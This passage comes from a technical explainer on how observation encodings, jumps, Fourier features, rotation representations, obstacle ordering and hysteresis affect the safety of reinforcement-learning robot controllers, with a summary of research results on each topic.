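This is risky if the average keeps updating after training. Suppose the robot moves to a smaller building and the average falls to 3.8 m. An input of −1.25 now corresponds to 0.05 m, so the robot brakes 20 cm too late. Freezing the average and standard deviation at the end of training prevents this.

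### Why networks learn sharp boundaries late

A large enough network could undo any invertible rescaling, so the success rates above must reflect how networks train. The likely cause is spectral bias, the tendency of neural networks to fit slowly varying functions first. One can write a function as a sum of waves, in which slow waves give the broad shape and fast waves give the sharp edges. Yang, Ajay and Agrawal (2022), in *Overcoming the Spectral Bias of Neural Value Approximation*, explain the bias with a standard approximation for very wide networks. In this approximation, training shrinks the error in each wave separately:

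error after t steps = e^(−ηλt) × initial error.

Here η is the learning rate, and λ is a number that depends on the network and is smaller for faster waves. In a standard network, λ is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the frequency (Li and Pathak, 2021, *Functional Regularization for Reinforcement Learning via Learned Fourier Features*). A wave ten times as fast therefore takes about a hundred times as many steps to learn.

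A safety boundary is a sharp edge, so a network first learns it as a gentle slope. By the same rule, halving the slope's width takes about four times as much training. Rescaling the input helps because it spreads the edge over a larger change in the observation, so lower-frequency waves can fit it.

Yang and colleagues demonstrated the bias on a small problem. The state is a number between 0 and 1, the reward equals the state, and each of two actions moves the state according to a random zigzag function. The resulting value function, which gives the best total reward obtainable from each state, is far more jagged than the zigzags. A four-layer network fitted it poorly after 400 passes through the data, even when the researchers trained it on the correct values. A twelve-layer network did no better, but the original network fitted well after 2,000 passes, which showed that it was large enough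 and needed more training.

They also found that the value function has more fast waves when the agent looks further ahead. If this carries over to safety critics, a critic that predicts collisions long in advance is harder to train than one that predicts them only for the next second.

### Fourier features and the dispute about them

Fourier features avoid spectral bias by having the network's first layer turn the observation into sine waves of many frequencies, so that later layers don't have to build fast waves. For the braking robot, one feature could be cos(2πx), with x in metres. Between 0.20 m and 0.30 m it falls from 0.31 to −0.31, about six times the change in x. The feature repeats every metre, so the network also needs slower waves to distinguish 0.2 m from 1.2 m.

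Yang and colleagues used only sines, with about 40 features per input. With these features, the network fitted the zigzag problem in 400 passes. On a simulated four-legged runner, an agent with Fourier features needed a sixth of the training updates to match a standard one. Li and Pathak used sines and cosines and also gave the network the original observation. Their agents learned clearly faster than standard ones on six of eight simulated movement tasks and slightly faster on the other two.

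The two teams explained their similar results in opposite ways. Yang and colleagues argue that standard networks miss real detail in the value function, which fast waves help them capture, while Li and Pathak argue that standard networks fit too much noise. A value network trains partly on its own earlier predictions, which are often wrong, and Li and Pathak chose low starting frequencies to filter out these errors. When they added random noise to the training targets, their agents lost less of their performance than standard agents did.

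*Frequency and Generalization of Periodic Activation Functions in Reinforcement Learning* (Mavor-Parker, Sargent and colleagues, 2024) tested both explanations by measuring the frequencies during training. Both designs ended up with similar, high frequencies wherever they started, because the network's weights grew. This contradicts Li and Pathak's report that the spread of these weights stayed close to its starting value. Both designs learned faster than standard networks on some tasks but were less robust to noise in the observations.

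The noise results don't conflict, because Li and Pathak added noise to the training targets and Mavor-Parker and colleagues added it to the observations. Observation noise matters for an agent in use, and the KLδ bound shows why it makes fast waves a risk. A 2 cm error in x changes cos(2πx) by at most 0.13, but it can change a wave ten times as fast by more than 1. Weight decay, which penalizes large weights during training, slowed the growth in frequency and restored part of the robustness.

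All three teams measured reward, not constraint violations. Their results support using Fourier features to learn a detailed function quickly, but whether these features make an agent safer depends on how accurate its sensors are.

### Ripples at a computed safety boundary

Neural reachability uses sine functions to represent the safety boundary itself. It trains a network to compute the smallest safety margin that the best possible control can guarantee from each state, and the boundary is where this margin is zero. DeepReach, a 2021 method, uses sine functions throughout its network because training needs accurate slopes as well as accurate values. *ConDR* (2026) points out that DeepReach can classify unsafe states as safe because its training penalizes overestimates and underestimates of the margin equally.

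Feng and colleagues compared a later version of DeepReach with their own method, which doesn't need the slopes. In one task, a simulated quadrotor has to fly through a gate in a wall, and the safety boundary has sharp corners. DeepReach's sine network produced "severe rippling artifacts" there. It had classified as safe 1.95% of the starting states from which flights failed, compared with 0.14% for the new method.

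Both figures look small because almost none of the random starting states could be kept safe. The sine network classified only about 2% of all states as safe, and the reported rates imply that more than 90% of those led to a crash or another violation. For the new method, only a few percent of the states classified as safe did. A statistical check could certify none of the sine network's safe region, but it certified a region covering 3.65% of all states for the new method.

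One would expect such ripples from fitting a corner with waves. However, the new method also divides time into short windows, trains its control policy differently and uses simulated flights to make corrections, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the sine functions. Some failures may also come from poor flying rather than a misplaced boundary. On a different problem with 40 and 80 dimensions, the two methods were about equally accurate.

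### From sampled states to the states between them

A Lipschitz constant can also turn a finite number of checks into a guarantee. A barrier function h is a safety score that is negative in every unsafe state and for which, wherever h is at least zero, some action keeps it from becoming negative. Researchers can train a network to be such a function, but they can test it only at sampled states. *Learning Robust Output Control Barrier Functions from Safe Expert Demonstrations* (2021) proves that the samples are enough under these conditions:

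1. Choose samples so that every unsafe state is within a distance ε of one of them.
2. Train h to be at most −γ at each of these samples, where γ is a positive margin.
3. Between a sample and any state near it, h can rise by at most Lₕ · ε, where Lₕ is its Lipschitz constant.
4. If Lₕ · ε < γ, h is therefore negative in every unsafe state.

This margin has the same form as KLδ, with the gap between samples in place of the state error. If h takes an encoded observation as input, its Lipschitz constant Lₕ is at most KL. *Learning Hybrid Control Barrier Functions from Data* (2020) extends the argument to the requirement that a suitable action exists, which needs a second Lipschitz constant that accounts for the system's motion.

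Here too, the band between safe and unsafe samples has a minimum width. Safe samples need a positive margin, so h has to rise by at least 2Lₕε across the band, which must therefore be at least 2ε wide. *Learning Robust Hybrid Control Barrier Functions for Uncertain Systems* (2021) notes that dropping safe samples near the unsafe set allows a smoother h but shrinks the certified safe set.

A larger Lₕ requires a smaller spacing between samples, and as with grid cells, the number of samples rises steeply as the spacing shrinks. With Lₕ = 10 and γ = 0.3, every state must be within 0.03 of a sample. An evenly spaced grid over a region one unit wide then needs about 600 samples in two dimensions and nearly five billion in six. Fast Fourier features can therefore greatly increase the number of samples needed to certify a network, even if they help it fit the boundary.

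Recent methods reduce the sampling needed but don't eliminate it. *Sample Efficient Certification of Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (2025) divides the states into regions and checks random samples in each. The number of samples still grows exponentially with the dimension, and the result holds only with a stated level of confidence. *Learning Control Barrier Functions with Deterministic Safety Guarantees* (2025) samples densely only where the conditions are hard to meet.

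The spacing can also follow the local slope of h. With the logarithmic distance encoding, the slope at 10 m is one-eleventh of the slope at the wall, so samples for a score computed from that encoding can be 11 times as far apart at 10 m. If the encoding has a jump and the score responds to it, the score has no Lipschitz constant at the jump. No spacing can then extend the guarantee across it, and the designer has to certify each side separately.

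## Which quantities cannot be encoded without a jump?

An encoding that gives every state its own observation must jump if it represents a heading as one number or a three-dimensional rotation as four or fewer numbers. Sorting obstacles into a list also creates jumps, whatever the sorting rule. Other encodings avoid the jumps in all three cases. Experiments show clearly that jumps make rotations harder for a network to output. The evidence of harm is weaker when the rotation is an input, as it is in an observation encoding.

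### A circle does not fit on a line

Suppose a robot measures its heading from −180° to 180°. As it turns through south, the reading jumps from 179° to −179°, although the two headings are only 2° apart. If the encoding divides the angle by 180 to scale it to between −1 and 1, the two encoded values differ by 1.99, almost the full range. If the encoding uses the angle's sine and cosine, as Safety Gym does, the encoded headings are only 0.035 apart.

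Measuring from 0° to 360° moves the jump to north but doesn't remove it, and no other formula for a single number can remove it either. To see why, suppose φ(θ) is a single number that changes continuously with the heading θ. Compare each heading with its opposite:

g(θ) = φ(θ) − φ(θ + 180°).

Turning by 180° swaps the two headings, so g(θ + 180°) = −g(θ). Since g is continuous and changes sign, it must be zero at some heading, and φ gives that heading and its opposite the same number. The cosine alone, for example, is continuous but equals 0 for both east and west. A robot that observes only the cosine can't tell whether it is facing a wall to the east or driving away from it.

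Encoding a heading as its sine and cosine avoids both problems. Two headings that differ by an angle δ are 2 sin(δ/2) apart in this encoding, and this distance is always between 0.64 and 1 times δ in radians. The encoding is therefore bi-Lipschitz, and the contrast is the same at every heading.

A jump in the encoding also means that a small sensor error can cause a large change in a smooth safety score. If the score has a Lipschitz constant of 1, a compass error of 2° can change it by at most 0.035 when the heading is encoded as its sine and cosine. With the scaled angle, the same error near south could change the score by up to 1.99.

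One number is enough to encode an angle that never goes all the way round. A steering angle between −35° and 35°, for example, never reaches the jump.

### Rotation in three dimensions

A drone or a gripper can turn about any axis. A rotation matrix describes its orientation with nine numbers in three columns, which give the directions of the object's own three axes. Several shorter encodings are common:

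- Euler angles describe the orientation as three successive turns, such as yaw, pitch and roll.
- Axis-angle uses three numbers that form an arrow. The arrow points along the axis of rotation, and its length is the angle.
- A quaternion describes a turn of angle α about an axis u with the four numbers (cos(α/2), sin(α/2)·u). Reversing all four signs gives the same orientation, so programs often keep only the version whose first number is positive.

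The table shows how much each observation changes when an object turns about its vertical axis from 179° to 181°. Angles are in radians.

| Encoding | Numbers | Change in observation | Observations per orientation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euler angles | 3 | 6.25 | One, except at gimbal lock |
| Axis-angle | 3 | 6.25 | One |
| Quaternion, one sign | 4 | 2.00 | One |
| Quaternion, either sign | 4 | 0.02, if the sign stays the same | Two |
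| First two matrix columns | 6 | 0.05 | One |
| Full matrix | 9 | 0.05 | One |

Besides wrapping around, Euler angles jump when an aircraft pitches through the vertical. Pitch normally stays between −90° and 90°, so if the nose rises from 89° past the vertical to 91°, the pitch reads 89° again and both yaw and roll change by 180°. Replacing each angle with its sine and cosine doesn't remove the jump, because the cosines of yaw and roll both change sign. At exactly 90°, yaw and roll turn the aircraft about the same axis, which engineers call gimbal lock, and infinitely many pairs of yaw and roll describe the same orientation.

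*On the Continuity of Rotation Representations in Neural Networks* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2018) states that any encoding of three-dimensional rotations in four or fewer numbers has a jump if it gives different rotations different codes. This follows from a known theorem in topology, which also shows that five numbers are enough. The paper gives jump-free encodings with five and six numbers. The six-number version keeps the first two columns of the rotation matrix, from which a program can calculate the third.

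### When a network has to output the rotation

Zhou and colleagues tested each encoding by training a network to convert rotation matrices into it. A fixed formula converted the network's output back into a matrix, and training reduced the difference between this matrix and the original. After 500,000 training steps, they tested each network on 100,000 random rotations.

When rotations were encoded as five or six numbers, the error never exceeded 2°. With quaternions, axis-angle and Euler angles, most errors were below 25°, but some reached 180°. The encodings with jumps had average errors up to 6 to 14 times as large as those of the encodings without jumps.

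More training can't remove the largest errors, because an ordinary neural network computes a continuous function. Xiang and Li (2020), in *Revisiting the Continuity of Rotation Representations in Neural Networks*, prove that any continuous function from rotation matrices to quaternions is wrong by 180° for at least one rotation:

1. Turn an object through a full circle about its vertical axis. The matrix returns to its starting value, so the network's output does too.
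2. Follow the correct quaternion through the same turn. Its angle α/2 covers only half a circle, so it ends with all its signs reversed.
3. The dot product of the network's output and the correct quaternion therefore changes sign during the turn, and must be zero at some point.
4. A dot product of zero between two quaternions means that their orientations differ by 180°.

These results matter when a separate network estimates an object's orientation and passes it to the control agent. In *On Representation of 3D Rotation in the Context of Deep Learning*, Pravdová, Gajdošech and colleagues (2024) trained such estimators on rendered images and on 3D scans of industrial bins, and found that the five- and six-number encodings worked better. But even these can fail if the object is symmetric. A plain square box looks the same after a quarter turn, so a network that receives only its shape can't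 distinguish the two orientations. Xiang and Li prove that no continuous estimator can then be correct for every orientation of the box, even if any of the orientations that look the same counts as correct.

### When the rotation is an input

A network that receives a rotation as input doesn't have to reproduce the jump. Suppose the right steering command is the sine of the robot's heading. In terms of the scaled angle x, this is sin(πx), which is smooth from −1 to 1 and has the same value at both ends, so a network can fit it easily.

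Nothing in the input indicates that the two ends of the scale represent the same heading, so the agent has to learn the response on each side separately, as at other jumps. Each end also has training examples on only one side, which tends to make the fit worse there.

*Learning with 3D rotations, a hitchhiker's guide to SO(3)* (Geist, Frey et al., 2024) concludes that jumps in an input "do not hinder learning", but that encodings with six or nine numbers still work better in practice. In one experiment, a network drew a coloured cube from its orientation. Rotation matrices gave the smallest error, and limiting quaternions to one sign improved their results.

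For designers who need a short encoding, they also suggest copying the training examples near each end of the scale to just past the other end. A heading of −179° would then also appear in the training data as 181°. In a test with randomly generated functions of a rotation, this clearly reduced the error with quaternions for simpler functions but made little difference for the most complicated ones. These experiments trained networks on known correct answers, without reinforcement learning.

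### Reinforcement learning with rotations as inputs

Schuck, Brüdigam and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning with Lie Group Orientations for Robotics*, tested all 36 combinations of the six encodings in the table as observations and as actions. In the simplest task, the agent turned a free-floating set of axes toward a random goal orientation by at most 18° per step. In another, a simulated robot arm had to turn its gripper to a goal orientation. The results are averages over 100 training runs for the axes and ten for the arm.

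The choice of encoding mattered more for actions than for observations, where the results were "less conclusive". However, Euler angles and quaternions with either sign consistently did worse as observations than the other encodings. Schuck and colleagues suggest this may be because these encodings can describe one orientation in several ways. The agent observes both its current orientation and the goal, so with either-sign quaternions each situation has four possible observations. One-sign quaternions, which jump at half turns but have no such duplicates, were not among the encodings that did worse.

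In *Learning and Optimization with 3D Orientations*, Ntagkas, Tsakonas and colleagues (2025) changed only how the agent observed its orientation. One agent had to turn a set of axes to a target orientation, and another had to fly a simulated quadrotor to a target point while performing a flip. Agents learned both tasks with every encoding, but with rotation matrices or quaternions they learned faster and their results varied much less between the five training runs. Agents using these two encodings also did better in tests that started from random orientations.

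The quaternion's sign may explain why the two studies seem to disagree about quaternions. Ntagkas and colleagues' simulator stored orientations as matrices and converted them to quaternions for the agent. This conversion normally picks one sign for each orientation, so their agents probably saw no duplicates. If so, both studies suggest that duplicate observations harm an agent's inputs more than a jump does.

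Both studies reported rewards or success rates on tasks without a safety constraint, so they show how the encoding affects learning speed and task performance but not where an agent would place a safety boundary.

A designer can sometimes keep the agent from reaching the jump. *A Primer on SO(3) Action Representations in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Schuck, Samy and Schoellig, 2025) compares encodings of actions for agents that always observe rotation matrices. The most reliable encoding described each turn relative to the current orientation, using axis-angle. It jumps at half turns, but the agent's turns were too small to reach the jump. In two drone tasks, Euler angles came second because a drone crashes before it tilts far enough for them to cause problems. The same reasoning should apply to observations. A drone that never tilts by more than 60° can observe its pitch and roll as plain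 angles, although its heading still needs a sine and a cosine.

### Sorted lists of obstacles

Designers often give an agent the positions of nearby obstacles in a list, with the nearest first. Suppose two identical obstacles are at (1, 0) and (0, 1), measured in metres from the robot, so both are 1 m away. If the robot moves slightly towards the obstacle at (1, 0), the observation is approximately (1, 0, 0, 1). If it moves slightly towards the other one, the observation is approximately (0, 1, 1, 0). All four numbers differ by about 1, so the observation changes by about √4 = 2 although the robot has hardly moved.

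In general, the jump is √2 times the distance between the centres of the two obstacles, so it is 1.4 when they are 1 m apart. A robot driving through the middle of a gap is equally far from the obstacles on either side, so the jump lies along the path where it has to steer most precisely.

When two obstacles swap places in the list, the jump comes from the other information about each obstacle, such as its direction, which moves with the obstacle. A list of distances alone has no jump, because the two distances are equal at the moment they swap.

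Sorting obstacles by something other than distance moves the jump but doesn't remove it. If the list is sorted by bearing from −180° to 180°, an obstacle that passes directly behind the robot moves from one end of the list to the other, and every other obstacle shifts by one place.

*Equivariant Frames and the Impossibility of Continuous Canonicalization* (Dym, Lawrence and Siegel, 2024) proves that no rule for ordering points in two or more dimensions is continuous. Two identical obstacles show why. If they move in a half circle around their midpoint, each ends up where the other began. They never meet, so a continuous rule cannot swap their places in the list, and the obstacle that started first must still be first at the end. But the obstacles occupy the same two positions as at the start, so the rule must also produce the original list, which contradicts this by putting the other obstacle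 first.

Permanent numbers, like those OmniSafe gives its hazards, avoid the jump but create duplicates: eight identical hazards can appear in 40,320 different orders.

*Fixed-Dimensional and Permutation Invariant State Representation of Autonomous Driving* (Duan, Yu and colleagues, 2021) discusses both problems for self-driving cars. The order of the list changes often in traffic, such as when a car overtakes the agent and moves from the place for the car behind to the place for the car in front. The list also has a fixed length, so the program has to leave out some cars in heavy traffic and fill the empty places with imaginary distant cars in light traffic.

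### Encodings that ignore the order

Duan and colleagues replace the list with a sum:

1. A small network h converts the position, speed and other measurements of each surrounding vehicle into a set of features.
2. The program adds up the features of all the vehicles.
3. The policy receives the total, together with information about the agent's own car and the road.

The total doesn't depend on the order of the vehicles, and it has the same length for any number of them. If h is continuous, the total also changes continuously as the vehicles move. It can still jump when a vehicle comes into sensor range, unless h is zero at the edge of the range.

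A sum can give different states the same encoding if h is too simple. Suppose h returns only an obstacle's position, with the forward coordinate first. Posts at (1, 1) and (1, −1) leave the path ahead open, while posts at (0.5, 0) and (1.5, 0) block it, but both pairs add up to (2, 0). If h also returns the square of the sideways coordinate, the sums differ, because the squares total 2 in the open case and 0 in the blocked one. Duan and colleagues prove that the sum can preserve all the information if h has more outputs than the total number of measurements across all vehicles. For eight vehicles with four measurements each, 33 outputs would be enough.

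Safety Gym's pseudo-lidar also doesn't depend on the order of the obstacles, but it sums contributions from all of them, so a near obstacle can't simply hide a farther one as it can in a lidar bin.

In six tests where a network had to reproduce a known driving policy, Duan and colleagues found that the sum reduced the error by 62.2% compared with a sorted list. The tests measured how closely the network matched the policy's outputs, not how often a car crashed.

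Huegle, Kalweit and colleagues trained driving agents with the same kind of design, known as Deep Sets (*Dynamic Input for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving*, 2019). These agents performed better overall than agents with fully connected, convolutional or recurrent networks, and coped better with unfamiliar situations. The networks differ in more than how they handle vehicle order, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from removing jumps.

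*Minimizing Safety Interference for Safe and Comfortable Automated Driving* (2021) applies Deep Sets to merging and crossing where the agent's view is partly blocked. According to the paper, a network may otherwise react differently to the same scene when the vehicles are listed in a different order. The agent sums the features of visible vehicles separately from those of "ghost" vehicles, which represent traffic that may be hidden.

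A designer who wants to keep an ordinary network can average its output over several orderings of the obstacles. Dym and colleagues prove that an unweighted average is guaranteed to be continuous only if it includes every possible order, which means 40,320 runs of the network for eight obstacles. A weighted average needs far fewer runs. The program sorts the obstacles along several fixed directions, runs the network on each sorted list, and weights each result in proportion to the smallest gap between any two obstacles along that direction. A list's weight falls to zero as two of its obstacles are about to swap places, so the average doesn't jump. For eight obstacles on a floor, 14 directions are enough, provided no two obstacles are in exactly the same place.

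Dym and colleagues tested this method on handwritten digits, each converted into 100 points in random order. A network that received the points in that order identified 25.5% of the digits correctly. Sorting the points from left to right raised this to 85.6%, and averaging over 25 sampled orderings raised it to 88.4%. Sorting thus added 60 percentage points, and removing the jumps added about three more. With one sampled ordering per digit, the method scored 75.5%, which is worse than sorting. To benefit from this method, an agent would have to run its network many times for each decision.

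## When do policies break constraints near a jump?

A policy is most likely to break a constraint near a jump when the correct action itself jumps, as when a robot has to pass a post on the left or the right. A continuous policy must also produce the actions in between, which lead straight into the post. A policy that can jump avoids this problem, but sensor noise may make it switch back and forth until it crashes.

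The encoding, the correct action and the true value function can each jump while the other two stay continuous:

| What jumps | Example | What stays continuous |
|---|---|---|
| The encoding | A heading of 179° or −179°, observed as one number | The correct action and the future cost |
| The correct action | A post straight ahead, with the robot 1 cm left or right of centre | The observation and the lowest possible future cost, which is zero |
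| The true value | A robot at 1 m/s, just more or just less than 0.25 m from the wall | The observation and the correct action, full braking |

### When only the encoding jumps

A robot that observes its heading as a single number has to learn its response separately on each side of south, where the number jumps, and it may learn different boundaries. Suppose it needs 1 m to stop from 2 m/s, and it starts braking 1.1 m from a wall when the number is positive but 0.9 m from it when the number is negative. It stops 10 cm from the wall in the first case and hits it at 0.6 m/s in the second.

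Compass noise can flip the reading across the jump from one step to the next. If the robot brakes in half of the steps between 1.1 m and 0.9 m, and in every step after that, it stops just as it touches the wall. The switching makes the motion jerky, but the result lies between the two learned responses, so it is dangerous only if one of them is wrong. More training can bring the two responses closer together, and encoding the heading as a sine and cosine removes the jump.

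### When the correct action jumps

Averaging is much more dangerous when the two responses are opposites. A car left of an obstacle's centre should steer left, and a car right of it should steer right. The average of the two is to drive straight ahead. Zou, Lyu and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Bifurcation in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, call this need for an abrupt change of action policy bifurcation. They prove that the following six statements can't all be true:

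1. The policy is Lipschitz continuous.
2. The system's motion is a Lipschitz continuous function of the state and action.
3. From every starting state, the system stays out of the forbidden region until time T.
4. From every starting state, the system is in the goal region at time T.
5. Any loop of states in the goal region can shrink to a point without crossing the forbidden region.
6. The starting states include a loop that can't shrink in this way, such as a ring around a post.

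If a robot can start anywhere around a post and must always reach the same open area, a continuous policy fails from at least one starting point. The robot either hits the post or doesn't arrive in time. A policy of never moving is continuous and safe, but the robot doesn't reach the goal.

The proof works like a rubber band around a post:

1. Place a robot at every point of a ring around the post, and let them all follow the same continuous policy.
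2. Robots that start close together stay close together, so at every later moment they still form a closed loop.
3. If no robot hits the post, the loop never crosses it, so the loop still surrounds the post.
4. At time T, all the robots are in the goal region, where the loop can shrink to a point without crossing the post.
5. The original ring has then shrunk to a point without crossing the post, which is impossible. At least one robot must have hit it.

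If all the robots approach the post from the same direction, a continuous policy can be safe by always passing on the left. Robots that start to the right of the post then take a detour and earn less reward. Zou and colleagues prove that a continuous policy can't match the best policy in such cases. Training for reward therefore pushes the agent towards passing on both sides, which a continuous policy can't do safely.

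### One centimetre from the centre

Zou and colleagues tested this with a simulated car. In one task, the car had to steer around a stationary obstacle and return to its path. In the other, a vehicle approached from the left, and the car had to speed up and pass first or slow down and let it through. They compared their own method, which can learn a jump, with two standard algorithms that learn continuous policies.

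In tests from random starting positions, all three policies seemed to satisfy the constraints, and the better of the two continuous policies earned about as much reward as the new method. The researchers then started the car at −0.01, 0 and +0.01 m from the centre of the road. Across these starts, the new method switched abruptly from passing on one side to passing on the other. The continuous policy changed its steering gradually, and the car violated the constraint.

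Zou and colleagues call such violations inevitable, which is true of a continuous policy that passes the obstacle sometimes on one side and sometimes on the other. But the cars appear to have started in front of the obstacle, so a continuous policy that always passed on the same side could have been safe. If so, the crashes resulted from what the agents learned and did not follow from the theorem.

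Random starts missed the problem because the dangerous positions form a narrow band. Suppose, as a simplification, that the car must steer by at least 0.1 radians to miss the obstacle, and that its steering changes by 10 radians per metre of sideways position. It then hits the obstacle if it starts within a band 2 cm wide. If the starts are spread evenly over 2 m, 50 random tests miss the band 61% of the time. If the steering changes ten times as steeply with position, the band narrows to 2 mm, and 50 tests miss it 95% of the time. Training a continuous policy to be steeper therefore makes the failure rarer and harder to find. Testers should look for places where the action changes sign and start the agent there.

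The researchers repeated the comparison with a warehouse robot driving at 0.3 m/s towards a square obstacle. With the continuous policy, the robot avoided the obstacle when it started to one side but hit it when it started in the centre. With the new method, it avoided the obstacle from every starting position they tried. The test shows that the failure can happen on a physical robot, but it doesn't measure how often.

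### Why a smoother encoding does not help

The theorem concerns policies that receive the state itself. By inference, it should also apply to agents that receive an encoding, because if the encoding φ and the policy π are both Lipschitz continuous, so is π(φ(s)), and the proof works for that function. Encoding a heading as a sine and cosine removes an artificial jump, but it can't create the jump that a policy needs to pass a post.

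The same limit applies to an ordinary recurrent network. Its memory also changes continuously, so robots that start close together with the same initial memory stay close together.

An encoding with a jump in the right place could help. If the designer adds an input that is 1 when the robot is left of the post's centre and −1 when it is right of it, a continuous network can steer in opposite directions on the two sides. The jump has to be where the action should change, so a jump at south in the compass reading would not help here.

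An experiment in *Hysteresis-Based RL* (de Priester, Sanfelice and van de Wouw, 2022) fits this inference. An agent had to move a point around a circle to a target, and it observed the point's coordinates, which are the cosine and sine of its angle. The researchers trained the agent with PPO, a standard algorithm that learns a continuous policy here, and added noise of magnitude 0.1 to its observations. The point reached the target from two of the starting positions they show, but got stuck when it started directly opposite the target, where both directions are equally good. The noise also contributed to this failure, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of continuity.

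### Policies that choose among several modes

The method that Zou and colleagues developed, called MUPO, lets a network represent two separate responses. For each state, the network outputs two candidate actions and a probability for each. The agent carries out the candidate with the higher probability:

π(s) = μᵢ(s), where i is the candidate with the highest probability.

The action can jump even when the two candidate actions and their probabilities change continuously. As the car crosses the centre of the road, "right" becomes more probable than "left", and the action jumps from "left" to "right" without passing through "straight ahead".

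Two further measures help the network learn this. A limit on its Lipschitz constant makes it harder for a single candidate to approximate the jump with a very steep slope. During training, the method also penalizes the policy for leaving out any of several good actions, because a common objective tends to produce only one of them.

Agents that choose from a short list of actions can jump as well. In a second task, de Priester and colleagues trained a vehicle with DQN, an algorithm that estimates the value of each action and picks the best. The vehicle had five steering options and learned to pass an obstacle on either side. With noise of magnitude 0.1 in its measured sideways position, it passed safely when it started 0.15 to either side of the centre line but crashed when it started on the line.

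### How small errors defeat a clean choice

Suppose a robot steers left when its position reading is left of the centre line and right when the reading is right of it. It moves 4 cm sideways at each step, and the reading can be off by 3 cm.

The robot is 2 cm left of the line, but the reading places it 1 cm to the right, so it steers right and ends up 2 cm right of the line. The next error is in the opposite direction, and the reading places the robot 1 cm to the left, so it steers back to 2 cm left of the line. If the errors keep alternating, the robot weaves along the line until it hits the post.

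Sanfelice, Messina and colleagues prove in *Robust hybrid controllers for continuous-time systems with applications to obstacle avoidance* that this can happen to any controller that chooses its action from the current measurement alone, even if its action can jump. A border separates the states from which the vehicle passes the obstacle on one side from those from which it passes on the other. If the vehicle starts within ε of this border, for any ε > 0, however small, measurement errors no larger than ε can keep it within ε of the border until it leaves the region under study, possibly by reaching the obstacle. MUPO has no memory either, so the same limit should apply to it.

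This is a worst-case result, and random errors are much less dangerous. If each error in the example is equally likely to be 3 cm to the left or to the right, the robot has a 1 in 2 chance of moving the correct way at each step. Once it does, it is 6 cm from the line, too far for a 3 cm error to change its choice. The chance that it is still weaving after five steps is 1 in 32, or about 3%. But errors in a real sensor may persist or depend on the robot's position, so a designer can't count on them to cancel out.

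### Remembering the choice

Hysteresis prevents the weaving by making the controller keep its current choice until the evidence clearly favours the other one. The robot in the example could store its chosen side and switch from left to right only when it appears to be more than 5 cm to the right, and vice versa.

When the robot switches to steering left, it appears to be at least 5 cm left of the line, so with errors of up to 3 cm it is actually at least 2 cm to the left. To switch back, it would actually have to be at least 2 cm to the right. Since it is now steering left, noise alone can't make it switch again. This works because the zone in which the robot keeps its current direction is 10 cm wide, more than twice the largest error. De Priester and colleagues require only that the zone be wider than the noise, but if errors of that size can go in either direction, the zone must be twice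 that wide to cover the worst case.

The zone can't be arbitrarily wide, because the robot must still be able to carry out its current choice from anywhere inside it. Close to the post, a robot 5 cm right of centre may no longer have room to pass on the left, so it has to choose early.

Sanfelice and colleagues designed a controller that applies this idea to routes. Each route has a function that measures how far the vehicle is from completing it and grows without limit near states where the route would be unsafe. In their obstacle example, the controller may change routes once the current route's value is 1% higher than the other's, and must change at 10%. They prove that the controller tolerates some positive amount of measurement noise. In a simulation with noise of magnitude 0.08, the vehicle changed routes once and reached its target.

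*Obstacle Avoidance via Hybrid Feedback* (2021) uses hysteresis to switch between a controller that steers the vehicle toward a target and one that steers it around an obstacle, with a guarantee that the vehicle stays safe and reaches the target. *Data-Assisted Vision-Based Hybrid Control for Robust Stabilization with Obstacle Avoidance* (2022) extends this kind of control to robots that estimate their position from camera images.

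### Hysteresis in a learned agent

These controllers need a designer who knows the possible routes. De Priester and colleagues find them from a trained agent instead:

1. Train an agent in the usual way.
2. Find the critical states, where a small change makes the agent go the opposite way.
3. Split the states into two sets along this border, one for each direction.
4. Extend each set past the border so that the two overlap.
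5. Train a separate policy on each extended set, starting from the original agent.
6. Keep using one policy until the observed state leaves its set, and then switch to the other.

Neither policy has to learn a jump, because each handles only one direction. With the same noise as before, the new agent reached the target in both tasks from every starting point shown, including those where the original agents got stuck or crashed.

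*MultiHyRL* (De Priester, Bell and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to several obstacles and a more realistic observation. The agent received an overhead image of its surroundings, its distance from the target and the angle between its heading and the target. The researchers tested the agent among eight and ten obstacles with four noise settings. The noise reversed direction at every step, the pattern most likely to cause switching.

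An ordinary PPO agent got stuck in front of obstacles from a few starting points even without noise, and from many with noise. The agent with hysteresis reached the target every time, though it usually took a slightly longer path. The method assumes the obstacles are far enough apart for the agent to see only one at a time. The noise affected the vehicle's measured position and heading, so the tests don't cover blurred or otherwise damaged images.

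The angle to the target was a single number between −π and π, so this encoding also has a jump when the target is directly behind the vehicle. De Priester and colleagues note that the vehicle's orientation poses another such problem, which hysteresis could also solve.

### Deliberate errors in the observations

Small observation errors can also cause violations where the correct action doesn't jump. In *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022) trained simulated robots to run between two boundaries below a speed limit, or to circle inside a safe area. They then altered only the robots' observations, each within a small range, choosing the errors to maximize either constraint violations or reward.

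Errors chosen to raise the reward were as dangerous as errors chosen to raise the cost. By definition, any policy that earns more than the best safe policy must exceed the cost limit. Reward-raising errors are also hard to notice, since the robot seems to perform well. In the running task with a car, the average cost per episode rose from 0.16 to 184, while the reward rose from 561 to 625.

Liu and colleagues also prove a bound that depends on the policy's smoothness. If the policy has Lipschitz constant L and an error of at most ε affects a single step, the expected future cost rises by at most

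2Lε · (p·c + γc/(1 − γ)).

Here c is the largest possible cost of a step, p is the highest probability of entering an unsafe state at the next step, and γ is the discount factor. Like the KLδ margin for safety scores, this bound grows with both steepness and error. It provides no useful limit at a jump, where L is infinite.

The best defence in this study was to train the agent on the harmful errors. The car's cost in the running task then stayed below 0.05, but its reward in error-free tests fell by about a tenth. In the circling task, this training cut the car's cost under the two kinds of error from 39–89 to 1–9, but its error-free reward fell by about 40%. Training with random noise did not help in the running task, where the cost remained at 184. Encouraging the policy to respond similarly to similar observations reduced that cost to 12–14, but in the circling task the cost was higher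 than with no defence.

The researchers varied the training and kept the encoding fixed, but the encoding determines how large a physical error a given ε represents. For a distance in metres, an error of 0.05 is 5 cm. If the program first divides the distance by 10, the same error is 50 cm. Comparing two encodings at the same ε could therefore make the one with lower contrast look less safe than it is.

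### What later defences add

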